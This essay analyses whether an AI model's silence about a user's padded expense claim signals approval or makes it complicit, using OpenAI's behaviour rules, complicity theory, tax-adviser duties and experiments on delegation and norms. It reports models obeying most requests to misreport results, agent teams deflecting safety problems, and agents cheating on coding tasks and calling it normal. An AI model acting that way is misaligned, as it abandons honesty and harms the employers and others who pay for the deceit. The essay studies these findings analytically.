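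If the assistant makes its remark and she replies, "Leave it as client. Nobody checks," she has overridden the guideline and perhaps the honesty rule, but she has also made her intent clear. A false expense claim probably counts as illicit, in which case the root rule applies and the assistant should refuse to list the dinner as a client meal. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. Even if the claim is valid, the assistant should decline and offer other ways to deal with the delay. The dinner is a similar but smaller case, because the expense is real but the label is false.

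She might object that the assistant is only reformatting her own text. The document does let an assistant translate, summarise or format material that it would not produce from scratch, but this exception applies to restricted and sensitive content, such as other people's private details, and doesn't override other rules.

These rules therefore recommend that the assistant first remark on the problem, then refuse that line if she insists. They offer little support for helping silently in a chat once the assistant has noticed the problem. The main exception is software in which no person reads the assistant's reply. For example, her firm's expense system might send the receipts to a model and accept only a table in return. OpenAI wants the model to do such conversions without comment, and in the equivalent coding example the model leaves the bug in place without mentioning it. The employee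 would see a finished claim in her firm's own system, which might look more like official approval than a chatbot's reply would.

Under these rules, users also do better by saying less. The employee gets her report without a remark if she leaves out the friend, gets it with a remark if she mentions him but stays vague, and gets a refusal if she is frank about her plan. This is hard to avoid when an assistant can judge only what people tell it, but users may learn to leave things out.

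None of this shows how OpenAI's models behave. The company describes the document as a target, usually written for behaviour up to about three months ahead, and says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI attributes the gap to several problems with training, which can lag behind the rules, can accidentally teach something that conflicts with them, and can't cover every situation. A model can also behave well in training for reasons that make it behave badly elsewhere. The company's own tests show compliance improving from one model to the next, but they use only a few examples for each rule.

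Assistants also face other pressures not to remark on small wrongs. In March 2026, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", which OpenAI said could interrupt the flow of a conversation. A sentence about the dinner is a caveat, and people would disagree about whether it is unnecessary. A developer that trains a model to drop needless caveats could easily remove some useful ones, because users who find a remark annoying will complain about it, while the employer who would have benefited never sees the conversation.

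### When several agents share the task

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks and can use other software. One agent might read the employee's receipts and message, a second sort the items into categories, and a third fill in the claim form. Each could leave it to the others to object.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied cooperative teams of AI agents, each trained to behave safely on its own. On software and consulting tasks, the teams could act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the term Darley and Latané used for witnesses to a seizure. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore or deflect a problem.

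The agents behave like human bystanders, but possibly for a different reason. An agent may have learned from human writing, or from training on divided tasks, that checking is somebody else's job. Whatever the cause, testing a single assistant could underestimate how often a team of them would let a padded claim through.

A team of agents can also miss the problem with the dinner simply because the first agent passes on only the receipts, so the others never learn about the friend. Their silence then shows no more approval than a calculator's would, and only the first agent has failed to object.

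The employee can't see any of this. She might assume that three agents are more likely to catch a problem than one. Suppose all three know about the friend and each would object to an unacceptable claim half the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects would be 87.5%. If working in a team reduces each agent's chance to 10%, the combined chance is only 27%. Under the formula for silence, starting from even odds, she would become 89% sure that the claim was acceptable when 58% would be justified. (The figures are invented, but the gap arises whenever users expect a team to be more careful than it is.)

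Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and mutual criticism among the agents did not reliably help. Teams did better when one agent was named safety lead, or when a coordinating agent published a safety specification for the others. For expense claims, the equivalent would be one agent whose job is to compare every item with the firm's policy and with anything the employee has said about it.

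## The difference between staying silent and taking part

An assistant that tidies the employee's report without comment stays silent about the dinner and also helps her claim for it. The five premises concern only the silence and what she learns from it. The assistant would still have to justify the help even if she learned nothing from its silence. Suppose it writes, "Tuesday's dinner probably shouldn't go down as a client meal," and then hands over a report that lists it as one. It has objected, but the firm may still lose $62 through a document the assistant prepared.

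### Silence, approval and contribution

Failing to object, signalling approval and contributing to a wrong often occur together, but not always. A stranger on the train home who reads the false line over the employee's shoulder and says nothing has only failed to object. Nobody expects strangers to comment on other people's expenses, so this silence doesn't signal approval, and it has no effect on the claim. A colleague who hears about the dinner and says "everyone does that" has signalled approval. A bookkeeper who protests about the label and then enters it has contributed to the wrong despite objecting.

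Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, set out what makes a person complicit in someone else's wrong. The person must meet three conditions:

- they contribute to the wrong, neither involuntarily nor by accident;
- they know that they are contributing, or their ignorance of it is culpable;
- they know that the other person's act is wrong, or their ignorance of that is culpable.

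A helper can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, though sharing it makes things worse. For example, a helper could be complicit in the padded claim without caring whether the employee gets her $62.

Failing to object to a wrong is often not complicity. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in their précis *On complicity and compromise*, note that someone who wilfully overlooks a wrong may contribute nothing to it. But overlooking a wrong does contribute to a later one if it encourages someone to commit it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the example of criminals who commit another crime because they know a witness won't report them.

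The argument about tacit approval also matters for complicity. If the assistant's silence leads the employee to pad her next claim, the silence contributes to that claim. If the silence doesn't influence her, the assistant can be complicit only through the help it gives. OpenAI's rules forbid helping with illicit plans partly because help is an "implicit endorsement", but contributing to a wrong is a reason not to help even if nobody takes the help as an endorsement.

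### "She would have done it anyway"

The employee could have typed "client dinner, $62" herself in ten seconds, so perhaps the assistant's help made no difference. The philosopher Christopher Kutz examines this kind of excuse in his book *Complicity*. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk about the book, Kutz starts from the common assumptions that people are accountable for a harm only if their actions made a difference to it and only if they could have controlled whether it occurred. But groups do very serious harm even when no member made a difference or had control. Kutz responds that people are accountable for what they take part in, whether or not their part changed the outcome.

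Lepora and Goodin require a causal link, but the contribution need not have changed the outcome. They call a contribution essential if the wrong would not have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if only some of the ways the wrong could have happened required it. A backup assassin's contribution is potentially essential even if the first assassin succeeds. The assistant's help would also be potentially essential if, on another evening, the employee might have been too tired to sort the receipts or unwilling to type the false label herself.

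The main reason to require that help make a difference before blaming the helper is that blame would otherwise spread to everyone remotely involved, including whoever made the employee's laptop. Both theories have other ways to prevent this. Lepora and Goodin ask what the contributor knew and how close they were to the wrong, while Kutz bases complicity on an individual's intention to take part. The requirement would also mean that, with several assistants easily available, every one of them could use the excuse "she would have used another one", even if they all prepared false claims all day. The excuse therefore looks weak, although whether help makes a difference still affects how much harm it does.

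Kutz's theory fits a single padded claim less well than Lepora and Goodin's does. An assistant asked to tidy a report takes part in the tidying, but it is unclear whether it intends to take part in the padding. The theory is also meant for collective harms, whereas the employee is guilty of the whole of the padding. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, defends an expanded version of Kutz's principle for wrongs such as genocide, where no individual contributor is guilty of the whole.

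### Four versions of the expense claim

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out their measure of a contributor's blame as a formula:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*R* is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and knew what they were contributing to. *B* is how bad the main wrong is. *C* is the size of the contribution, which is greater if the contribution is more central to the wrong, closer to it in the causal chain or harder to reverse. *S* is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

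The table applies the formula to the dinner, on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented. *B* is 0.1 because the wrong is minor, and *S* is 0 throughout. Philosophers disagree about whether software can deserve blame, so the scores are for a human bookkeeper in the assistant's place.

| What the bookkeeper knows and does | *R* | *C* | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats the report, knowing nothing of the friend | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
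| Learns of the friend after finishing, and says nothing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Knows of the friend and formats the report | 1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Knows of the friend and submits the claim | 1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The formula works better as a list of relevant factors than as a way to calculate blame. Its second term leaves out how bad the wrong is, so a bookkeeper who shared the employee's purpose to a degree of just 0.1 would get more blame for sharing it than for submitting the claim for a $62 dinner, which seems harsh.

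**The assistant doesn't know about the wrongdoing.** The employee pastes in her receipts and never mentions the friend. The assistant's work still goes into a false claim, but nothing on a restaurant receipt shows that the other diner wasn't a client. Much expense software has only this kind of information. Microsoft's *Expense Agent overview* describes a system that reads receipts forwarded to a shared mailbox, extracts the merchant, date, amount and currency, and creates the expense lines. Innocent ignorance is an excuse, but a company would be culpable for its ignorance if it built its system to discard messages that revealed false claims so that nobody would have to deal with them.

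**The assistant learns of the private dinner after finishing the report.** The employee writes, "Thanks! Luckily nobody asks who the client was." The assistant didn't know about the wrong when it did the work, but she hasn't submitted the claim yet, so a remark could still prevent the loss. If the assistant says nothing, its silence contributes only by encouraging her. If she had mentioned the friend a month after the firm paid, the silence could no longer affect that claim, though it might affect her next one.

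In this case, the assistant knows about the false label while it formats the report. Objecting would remove any tacit approval, but the assistant would contribute just as much if the label stayed in. To avoid contributing, it would have to correct the line or leave it out. The rest of the report might be useful enough to justify helping anyway. Lepora and Goodin, writing about aid workers, discuss supplying a warlord in order to reach starving people. They accept that this can be the lesser evil, but think it is more accurate to admit that it is still an evil.

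An assistant that submits the claim itself makes the false statement to the accounts department, and a submission is harder to reverse than a draft. It could also stop the claim by not sending it, whereas if it had only formatted the report, the claim could go ahead without any further action from it. The assistant might still be only a contributor. Lepora and Goodin count a getaway driver as one of the main wrongdoers because the driver has adopted the gang's plan, while someone who merely goes along with a plan is complicit in it.

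Agents that could do this are already on sale. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Like an expense claim, this is a request for money on the user's behalf.

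SAP Concur, which sells travel and expense software, lets employees create and submit expense reports through an AI assistant. ERP Today's *SAP Concur Fusion 2026* (2026) describes two more agents, one that fills in reports and another that checks receipts and flags discrepancies before submission.

Many of these products have the user approve the final step. If the employee clicks "submit", she makes the decision and can't say the agent acted without her. But her approval doesn't change what information the agent has or what it does.

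### What people ask machines to do for them

Help from a machine matters more if it leads people to cheat when they otherwise wouldn't have. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and seven colleagues tested this with 13 experiments. In the basic task, American participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported them for one cent per spot. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

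In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. The researchers varied how people instructed the program.

| How the participant reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Entered the numbers personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number the die could show | about 75% |
| Chose example reports to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

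The researchers had predicted that people would cheat more with the examples and the dial, because neither required them to state a lie explicitly. They had not expected the fall from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, since a false rule is about as blatant as a false report. The figure for the dial is partly due to counting any setting short of full accuracy as cheating, but the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead. In a second study of 801 people, those assigned a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, whichever method they had, and they were about as dishonest as people who had no choice.

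People instruct assistants in ordinary language, and the results for ordinary language were closer to those for the rules than to those for the dial. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for a language model. The writers said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the human and those for the model. The researchers then gave the instructions to language models and to 975 other people, who could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted.

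Both the humans and the models nearly always obeyed requests for honesty. When the writer wanted a six reported every time, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%. Many humans reported honestly even though it cost them money.

The fourth study tested a more realistic form of cheating, tax evasion. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it in tax, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine agent to declare 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference. The models obeyed about 60% of requests to declare nothing. The researchers suggest that the models may have been more cautious because tax evokes well-known norms. Across the die and tax tasks, humans obeyed only about 25% to 40% of requests for full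 cheating.

In the die task, 55 of the instructions written for a machine asked for full cheating. A model that followed 98% of them would carry out about 54, while humans who followed 40% would carry out 22. So even if people give machines and humans the same instructions, a machine can increase cheating by refusing less often.

The researchers also tried adding messages to discourage the models from cheating. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on any model except GPT-4. The most effective message flatly prohibited misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's instructions, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add it. For expense claims, this suggests that an employer would do better to forbid the assistant to label private meals as client meals than to remind it about honesty. However, three of the four models still mostly cheated in the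 die task when the prohibition was in the system prompt.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were only a few cents. The researchers measured what the agents reported, so the results don't show whether a model would have objected while obeying. The requests for full cheating were also deliberate, unlike a mention of a friend in a message about a total.

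When people could choose an agent by its record in the die task, they preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A developer whose assistant objects to padded claims might therefore lose some users to one whose assistant doesn't. However, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people behave better in a game about a shared risk.

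### What people think a machine may do for someone

Whether people would accept an agent that refused to submit the claim depends partly on injunctive norms. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States about language models that act on someone's behalf. Participants rated how appropriate various acts were and earned a bonus if they matched the most common answer. The bonus gave them a reason to report what they thought others approved of, so the ratings measure perceived norms.

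In the British experiment, one person had £10 to divide with another, who had to accept the division. Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate, whether the person or a language model acting for them chose it. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate when the model chose, including every split that favoured the person it acted for. The largest difference, 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, was for giving the other person £4. People may therefore judge an agent that files a padded claim more harshly than a human assistant who does the same.

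In the American experiment, the second person could reject the offer, leaving both people with nothing. Participants judged it about as appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on that person's behalf as for the person to reject it. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't object to machines enforcing fairness.

This only weakly supports an agent's refusal to submit the dinner. The model in the game rejected somebody else's offer on its user's behalf, whereas the agent would be turning down its own user. Participants also found it more appropriate to reject a generous offer if a model had made it, which Niszczota and Antoniou explain as a dislike of machines giving away too much of their user's money. An employee might see a refusal to claim $62 the same way, although the firm never owed her the money.

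### What a tax adviser must tell a client

Some human helpers have a legal duty to speak up. In the United States, Treasury rules known as Circular 230 govern people who represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service. The current text appears in eCFR's *Duties and Restrictions Relating to Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service*. Under section 10.21, a practitioner who knows that a client has made an error in a tax return, or left something out, "must advise the client promptly" of the problem and its consequences.

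This closely matches the version in which the assistant learns of the friend after finishing. Suppose the employee were self-employed and had deducted the dinner on last year's return. At a 24% rate, the deduction would have saved her at most $15 in income tax. Her adviser would still have to tell her about the error, because section 10.21 makes no exception for small ones. The accountants' own professional standard does exempt errors with an insignificant effect on the tax owed, according to The Tax Adviser (2013), a magazine for tax professionals. Even the rules for human professionals therefore differ on whether to mention minor wrongs.

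Other parts of Circular 230 cover the remaining versions. An adviser may generally rely in good faith on what a client provides without checking it, so an adviser who had never heard about the friend would be excused. But the adviser may not ignore the implications of what the client has said, and must make reasonable inquiries if the information looks incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete. If the client said, "The Tuesday dinner was actually with a friend," the adviser would clearly need to ask about it.

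An adviser who knows the truth also may not wilfully prepare or sign a return that takes a position without a reasonable basis. This rule would prohibit both formatting the claim and submitting it, although submitting it is the larger contribution. In written advice, the adviser may not consider the chance that the IRS won't audit the return, so "nobody checks" would not justify the claim.

The duty to speak is still limited. The Tax Adviser points out that Circular 230 doesn't require the client to correct the error, or the adviser to stop working for a client who refuses. The adviser generally can't report the error to the IRS without the client's permission. So Circular 230 requires the adviser to tell the client about a past error and forbids helping with a new one, but the client decides whether to correct the old return.

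The first of several differences between an AI assistant and these advisers is that the assistant has no licence to lose. As the IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026) explains, Circular 230 binds lawyers, certified public accountants and certain other practitioners, who risk suspension or disbarment if they break it. Preparing tax returns, even for pay, doesn't by itself make someone a practitioner, and the role of the employee's assistant is closer to an unlicensed preparer's. When a practitioner uses AI, the duties stay with the practitioner, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*.

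Section 10.21 applies to an adviser whom the client has retained, so it is clear whom the adviser serves. The employee, however, may be using an assistant paid for by her firm, which is also losing the $62. That strengthens the case for objecting, but makes it less obvious that the assistant should leave the final decision to her.

A tax adviser also knows the rules that apply to the return and can ask about the client's circumstances. The assistant may have a few receipts, one ambiguous sentence and no copy of the firm's expense policy. It could honestly say the dinner doesn't match its label, but might be wrong to say she can't claim it.

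Finally, confidentiality makes it safer for a client to be frank with an adviser. But if the employee's chat runs on her firm's account, her manager may be able to read it, including any remark about the dinner.

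## Whether many private conversations can change what is normal

If the first four premises hold and silent help makes the employee slightly more likely to claim for a private dinner after her next trip, her firm might lose another $62. The fifth premise is the much broader claim that enough small changes of this kind would make padding more common and more accepted, even among colleagues who have never used an assistant.

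### One adviser with millions of clients

Human advisers differ from one another. Suppose half of all accountants would mention the Tuesday dinner. If 1,000 employees each ask a different accountant, about 500 will hear an objection, almost always between 450 and 550. Now suppose all 1,000 ask the same AI model, whose developer was equally likely to train it to mention such things or to ignore them. The expected number of objections is still 500, but the actual number will be close to either 1,000 or 0.

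A shared adviser therefore doesn't make silence more likely. But if the adviser is wrong, nearly everyone gets the same wrong answer. Two employees who compare notes would find that both their assistants had let the dinner pass, and they might mistake one opinion for two. Trying a rival company's model may not help much, since eleven of the fourteen combinations in *TenetBench* went along with most of the improper requests.

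Real models are less uniform than this, because their replies vary with the user's wording and by chance. Still, AI seems to make people's work more alike. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI made individuals more creative but reduced the variety of ideas across users.

Even a slight effect could add up. If 10 million people a year asked for help with a padded claim, and the assistant's silence led one in a hundred of them to pad one more claim, firms would pay for 100,000 extra dinners, or $6.2 million. But a large total wouldn't necessarily mean that norms had changed. In an office of 200 people who had all asked an assistant, two would have padded an extra claim, and their colleagues would probably not notice.

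### What colleagues can and can't see

The main objection to the fifth premise is that chats are private. If a manager announces at a meeting that private dinners are fine, everyone there knows that the others heard it too, so they can all expect one another to relax. An assistant's silence reaches only one employee, so colleagues learn nothing from it.

Employers, teachers and colleagues still tell people what they expect. The employee may have signed an expense policy or seen the accounts department send back someone's claim. These signals come from the group whose norm it is, so they should count for more than an outsider's reaction.

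ACFE's figures suggest that colleagues do still object, at least when the sums are large. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in its 2026 report, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered nearly a quarter of the cases. (The report can include only frauds that somebody discovered, so it may make colleagues look more vigilant than they are.)

Schools may be sending weaker signals, at least about AI. Many are still deciding whether and how to let students use it for coursework, according to a school psychology researcher's article in Fortune (2026). Students without a clear rule have less to weigh against an assistant's reaction.

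Privacy can also keep a mistake from being corrected. If a manager tells a meeting that the staff accept something they don't, somebody can disagree, but nobody can disagree with a chat they haven't seen. If most people in an office wrongly concluded from private chats with their assistants that the others accepted padding, the result would be pluralistic ignorance, and it could last because nobody would know they were wrong.

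Padded claims are also less private than the chats behind them, because managers sign them and colleagues mention them to each other. If the premise is true, these claims are probably how the effect would reach people who don't use assistants. They would learn from what users did, without knowing what any assistant had let pass.

### A simple model of the disagreement

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *m* be the share of people who think padding is accepted. Each month, silence persuades a fraction *a* of the people who don't yet think so, and correction by others changes the minds of a fraction *b* of those who do. The monthly change in *m* is

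*a*(1 − *m*) − *bm*.

The share stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at *m* = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.08, it settles at 20%. Each month, silence then persuades 2% of the remaining 80%, which is 1.6% of everybody, and correction changes the minds of 8% of the 20%, also 1.6%. Doubling *a* or halving *b* raises the settled share to 33%. If silence has no effect, *a* is zero and so is the settled share, however many people use assistants.

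People who accept the fifth premise must think that *a* is large enough to matter next to *b*. Those who reject it can point to the privacy of chats and the influence of employers, which suggest a small *a* and a large *b*. None of the experiments described so far gives a value for either.

The model also treats silence as the cause of every change of mind in favour of padding, which is unrealistic because people learn about padding from colleagues too. If other influences contribute 0.02 a month and silence adds 0.002, the share settles at 21.6% instead of 20%, a difference that a careful survey could easily miss.

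A more important assumption is that correction stays equally strong however many people come to accept padding. Someone who thinks padding is accepted is unlikely to tell a colleague off for it. If only the people who still object correct others, the monthly change becomes *a*(1 − *m*) − *bm*(1 − *m*), and the share settles at *a* ÷ *b*, or at 100% if *a* is as large as *b*. The table compares the two versions, with *b* at 0.08 throughout.

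| *a* | Settled share if correction stays constant | Settled share if only objectors correct others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.04 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.08 | 50% | 100% |

In the second version, each person who comes to accept padding also stops correcting others, so the effect of silence compounds. The last row resembles the community that stopped being honest after the thieves arrived. But *m* describes only what people believe. Whether they pad their claims depends on the fourth premise, and in the experiments on peers, such beliefs had a small effect on conduct.

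### Tipping points

Some norms hold for a long time and then change quickly. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that produced such a change on purpose. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name.

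The researchers then added players who worked for them and always pushed a different name. In five groups, these committed players made up less than 25% of the total, and by the end only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups, the committed players made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the others switched. In one case, success depended on a single extra committed player.

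The 25% figure refers to people who promote a new convention and never give way, whereas *m* counts people who merely believe something about their colleagues. So although doubling the effect of silence in the model raises the share from 20% to 33%, this doesn't show that a group would reach the tipping point. Centola and colleagues also say that they don't expect 25% to be a universal figure. In their theoretical model, the tipping point rises with the number of past encounters that people remember.

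The incentives are different too. In the naming game, a player who stuck to the old name lost money whenever a partner used the new one. If the employee claims honestly while her colleagues pad their claims, she only misses out on the extra $62. Players also saw their partner's choice in every round, but people don't see one another's chats.

Like a committed player, an assistant can give every user the same response, however many disagree. But the employee isn't trying to match the assistant's behaviour and gains nothing by agreeing with it about dinners. The experiment shows that a minority can overturn a convention when people need to coordinate, so it gives little reason to expect a sudden change in norms about padding.

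### Habits that carry over to other people

Gu and colleagues propose another way private chats could affect people outside them. They use the term "norm leakage" for habits of communication that people form with AI and carry over to humans. They are mainly concerned with politeness and reciprocity. For example, someone who spends all day giving curt orders to an assistant that never objects might become curt with colleagues.

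In an experiment by Tey and colleagues, people worked with GPT-4. Some were told it was an AI, and others were told it was a person called Alex. Those who thought they were working with an AI used more demanding language, and afterwards they judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. The effect on their judgments was small (0.24 standard deviations). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random member of the AI group would have been harsher than a random member of the Alex group about 57% of the time. In another study, 4,171 people played economic games, and those who had met uncooperative bots cooperated less with humans afterwards.

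None of this evidence concerns dishonesty, and most of it covers only a short time after a conversation. Gu and colleagues mention one four-week study in which heavier users of AI reported socialising less with real people, but the study had no comparison group without AI. They also accept that some people may become more considerate by practising patience with an assistant.

Their account does suggest how assistants could weaken correction by other people. They argue that people who are used to an agreeable assistant may find it strange or frustrating when a human enforces a norm. If so, the employee might resent a question from the accounts department that she would once have accepted. In the model, *b* would fall, even if she had learned nothing about her colleagues from the assistant's silence.

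The most relevant experiment they cite is about whether people punish wrongdoers. In *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025), participants played two games. In the first, either a person or an AI gave them an unfair share. In the second, they could give up something of their own to punish a different person who had behaved selfishly.

In the first experiment, with 499 people, 18.7% of those treated unfairly by a person chose to punish, compared with 11.7% of those treated unfairly by an AI. Two further experiments, one a year before ChatGPT's release and one a year after, each found a gap of about ten percentage points. In the last experiment, with 1,004 people, the unfair treatment in the first game concerned time instead of money, and the choices in the second game had real consequences. The rates were 77.4% for those treated unfairly by a person and 64.0% for those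 treated unfairly by an AI. Punishment was more common in the later experiments, which added a fair player to the second game. The researchers argue that people blame an AI less than a human for the same unfairness, and that this leaves them less keen to punish injustice afterwards.

If dealing with machines makes people less willing to punish wrongdoing, they might correct less of it at work. But everyone in these experiments had been treated unfairly, so the gap might arise because mistreatment by a person makes people more eager to punish, while mistreatment by an AI has no effect. The employee's case also differs from the experiments because her assistant treats her well, and any unfairness in its help is to her employer. A closer parallel might be a manager who learns that an assistant prepared a false claim, blames nobody much, and lets that claim and the next one go.

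AI agents that work in teams may also pass norms to one another. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, November 2026) tested agents on coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating. When a scripted teammate announced that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", 13.7% of the agents that cheated called this normal, often describing it as the team's norm, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Agents with a silent teammate cheated about as often as the same models working alone. Silence therefore had little effect in this test, although the silent teammate had not been asked to help with anything and the agents were not people.

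### Student cheating since ChatGPT

If assistants have already changed what is normal, the change should be easiest to find among students, who adopted them early and in large numbers. Surveys mostly don't show it. *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023) says that 60% to 70% of students reported cheating in some way in the previous month, a figure that stayed about the same or fell slightly after ChatGPT's release. Much of the evidence comes from American high schools. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) compared three of them before and after the release. A later survey of 4,354 students at six schools, *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026), also concluded that AI had not changed patterns of academic integrity.

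Records of students' actual behaviour look very different. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things around on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 31% among high-school students, 27% among college students and 9% among middle-school students. It did not detectably change among fifth-graders, who presumably have less access to chatbots.

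College placement tests gave the clearest sign that chatbots were responsible. The relative time students spent on word problems fell by about 12% when the test was unsupervised, but didn't fall when it was supervised. Four of the paper's five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company that sells ALEKS, but it is hard to see why the company would want this result.

The surveys and the records may both be right. Students might use chatbots constantly without regarding it as cheating, and pasting in a practice problem may not break any rule. The head of research at Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies young people and technology, told Education Week (2026) that both students and teachers find it hard to say where cheating begins. If students stop thinking of something as wrong, they will also stop reporting it as cheating, so survey results could look stable because the norm had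 changed. The figures may also be stable because students are embarrassed to admit cheating. Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys designed to reduce this embarrassment, in which 20% to 34% of college students said they had used AI to cheat.

In British universities, AI cheating may have partly replaced plagiarism. The Guardian's *Revealed* used freedom of information requests to collect figures from 131 universities. Proven plagiarism fell from 19 cases per 1,000 students in 2019-20 to 15.2 in 2023-24. NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI*, which draws on the same data, reports that proven AI cheating rose from 1.6 cases per 1,000 in 2022-23 to 5.1 in 2023-24. Together, the 2023-24 rates total 20.3, slightly above the 19 for plagiarism alone in 2019-20, before chatbots were widely available. Early figures for the following year are 8.5 for plagiarism and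 7.5 for AI cheating, a total of 16.

These totals are rough because not every university kept records for each year or category. They also depend on how universities prove misconduct. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) examined the procedures of all 140 British universities and found that they increasingly rely on declarations, oral examinations and admissions. A university that starts questioning students in person could prove more or fewer cases even if the same number of students cheat.

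Students' beliefs about one another bear more directly on the argument about silence. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers in the autumn of 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI*, and 59% thought that students at their school used AI to cheat at least somewhat often. Among the 54% who had used chatbots for schoolwork, the figure was 76%, which implies about 39% among the rest.

The third premise would predict this gap, but, as in the older research on student cheating, teenagers who use chatbots may be judging others by themselves or reporting what their friends do. The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) points out that Pew did not ask them whether they had used chatbots to write their own assignments, so the survey can't show whether they overestimated their classmates' cheating. Pew asked about classmates' cheating only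 once, so the answers don't show whether this perceived norm has changed.

### Expense fraud

Trends in expense fraud are even harder to establish. Companies that sell software for catching false claims have a commercial reason to report a rise. ACFE doesn't have the same interest, although it trains and certifies fraud examiners. In its 2026 report, expense schemes made up about 14% of asset misappropriation cases, in which employees stole or misused their employer's resources. PYMNTS's *Nearly One-Third Of Expense Fraud Committed By Executive Management* gives 13.8% for an earlier edition.

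The similarity is very weak evidence of how common padding is, because the share would stay the same if every kind of fraud doubled. Even a rise in the number of cases might only mean that more fraud examiners had answered the survey. ACFE's director of research said the earlier edition was meant to examine reported cases, not to measure whether fraud had increased.

Fraud examiners also mainly see claims that have already become serious, so if thousands of employees each began claiming one extra dinner a year, these figures would probably not change.

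### What a rise would prove

Even a clear rise in cheating or padding would not show that silence had caused it. Chatbots can write an essay in seconds and image generators can produce a fake receipt, so people might cheat more simply because it is easier, even if every assistant objected every time. Employers might also have tightened their rules or begun checking more claims, or staff might be short of money. Stable figures would not prove silence harmless either, because better detection could have offset its effect.

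A better test is whether people commit more of the wrongs that assistants can't help with. If AI only makes cheating easier, only the kinds it helps with should increase, but if its silence has loosened norms more generally, students should also copy more from their neighbours in handwritten exams. The fall in ordinary plagiarism at British universities counts slightly against a general loosening, though students who used to copy from websites may simply have switched to chatbots.

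A developer could test this more conclusively by having its assistant remark on doubtful expenses at a random half of the firms that use it and stay silent at the rest. The developer would need to assign whole firms, not individual employees, because the fifth premise is about how a norm spreads among colleagues. After a year, researchers could compare the claims at the two sets of firms and ask staff what they thought their colleagues accepted. The most informative answers would come from employees who had never used the assistant.

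## The costs of speaking up

A developer could learn both the benefits and the harms of speaking up by having its assistant remark on doubtful expenses at only half of its client firms. Some honest employees would feel accused, some dishonest ones would resent being caught, and a few of each might switch to another assistant. These harms matter even to someone who accepts all five premises about silence, because a remark can do more harm than the silence it replaces.

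### Accusing honest people

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 expense claims, 30 of them padded, and comments whenever it suspects padding. If it notices 80% of the padded claims and wrongly suspects 5% of the honest ones, it makes 24 correct remarks (80% of 30) and about 48 mistaken ones (5% of 970). About two-thirds of its remarks are wrong, despite the low error rate on honest claims, because honest claims are far more common than padded ones.

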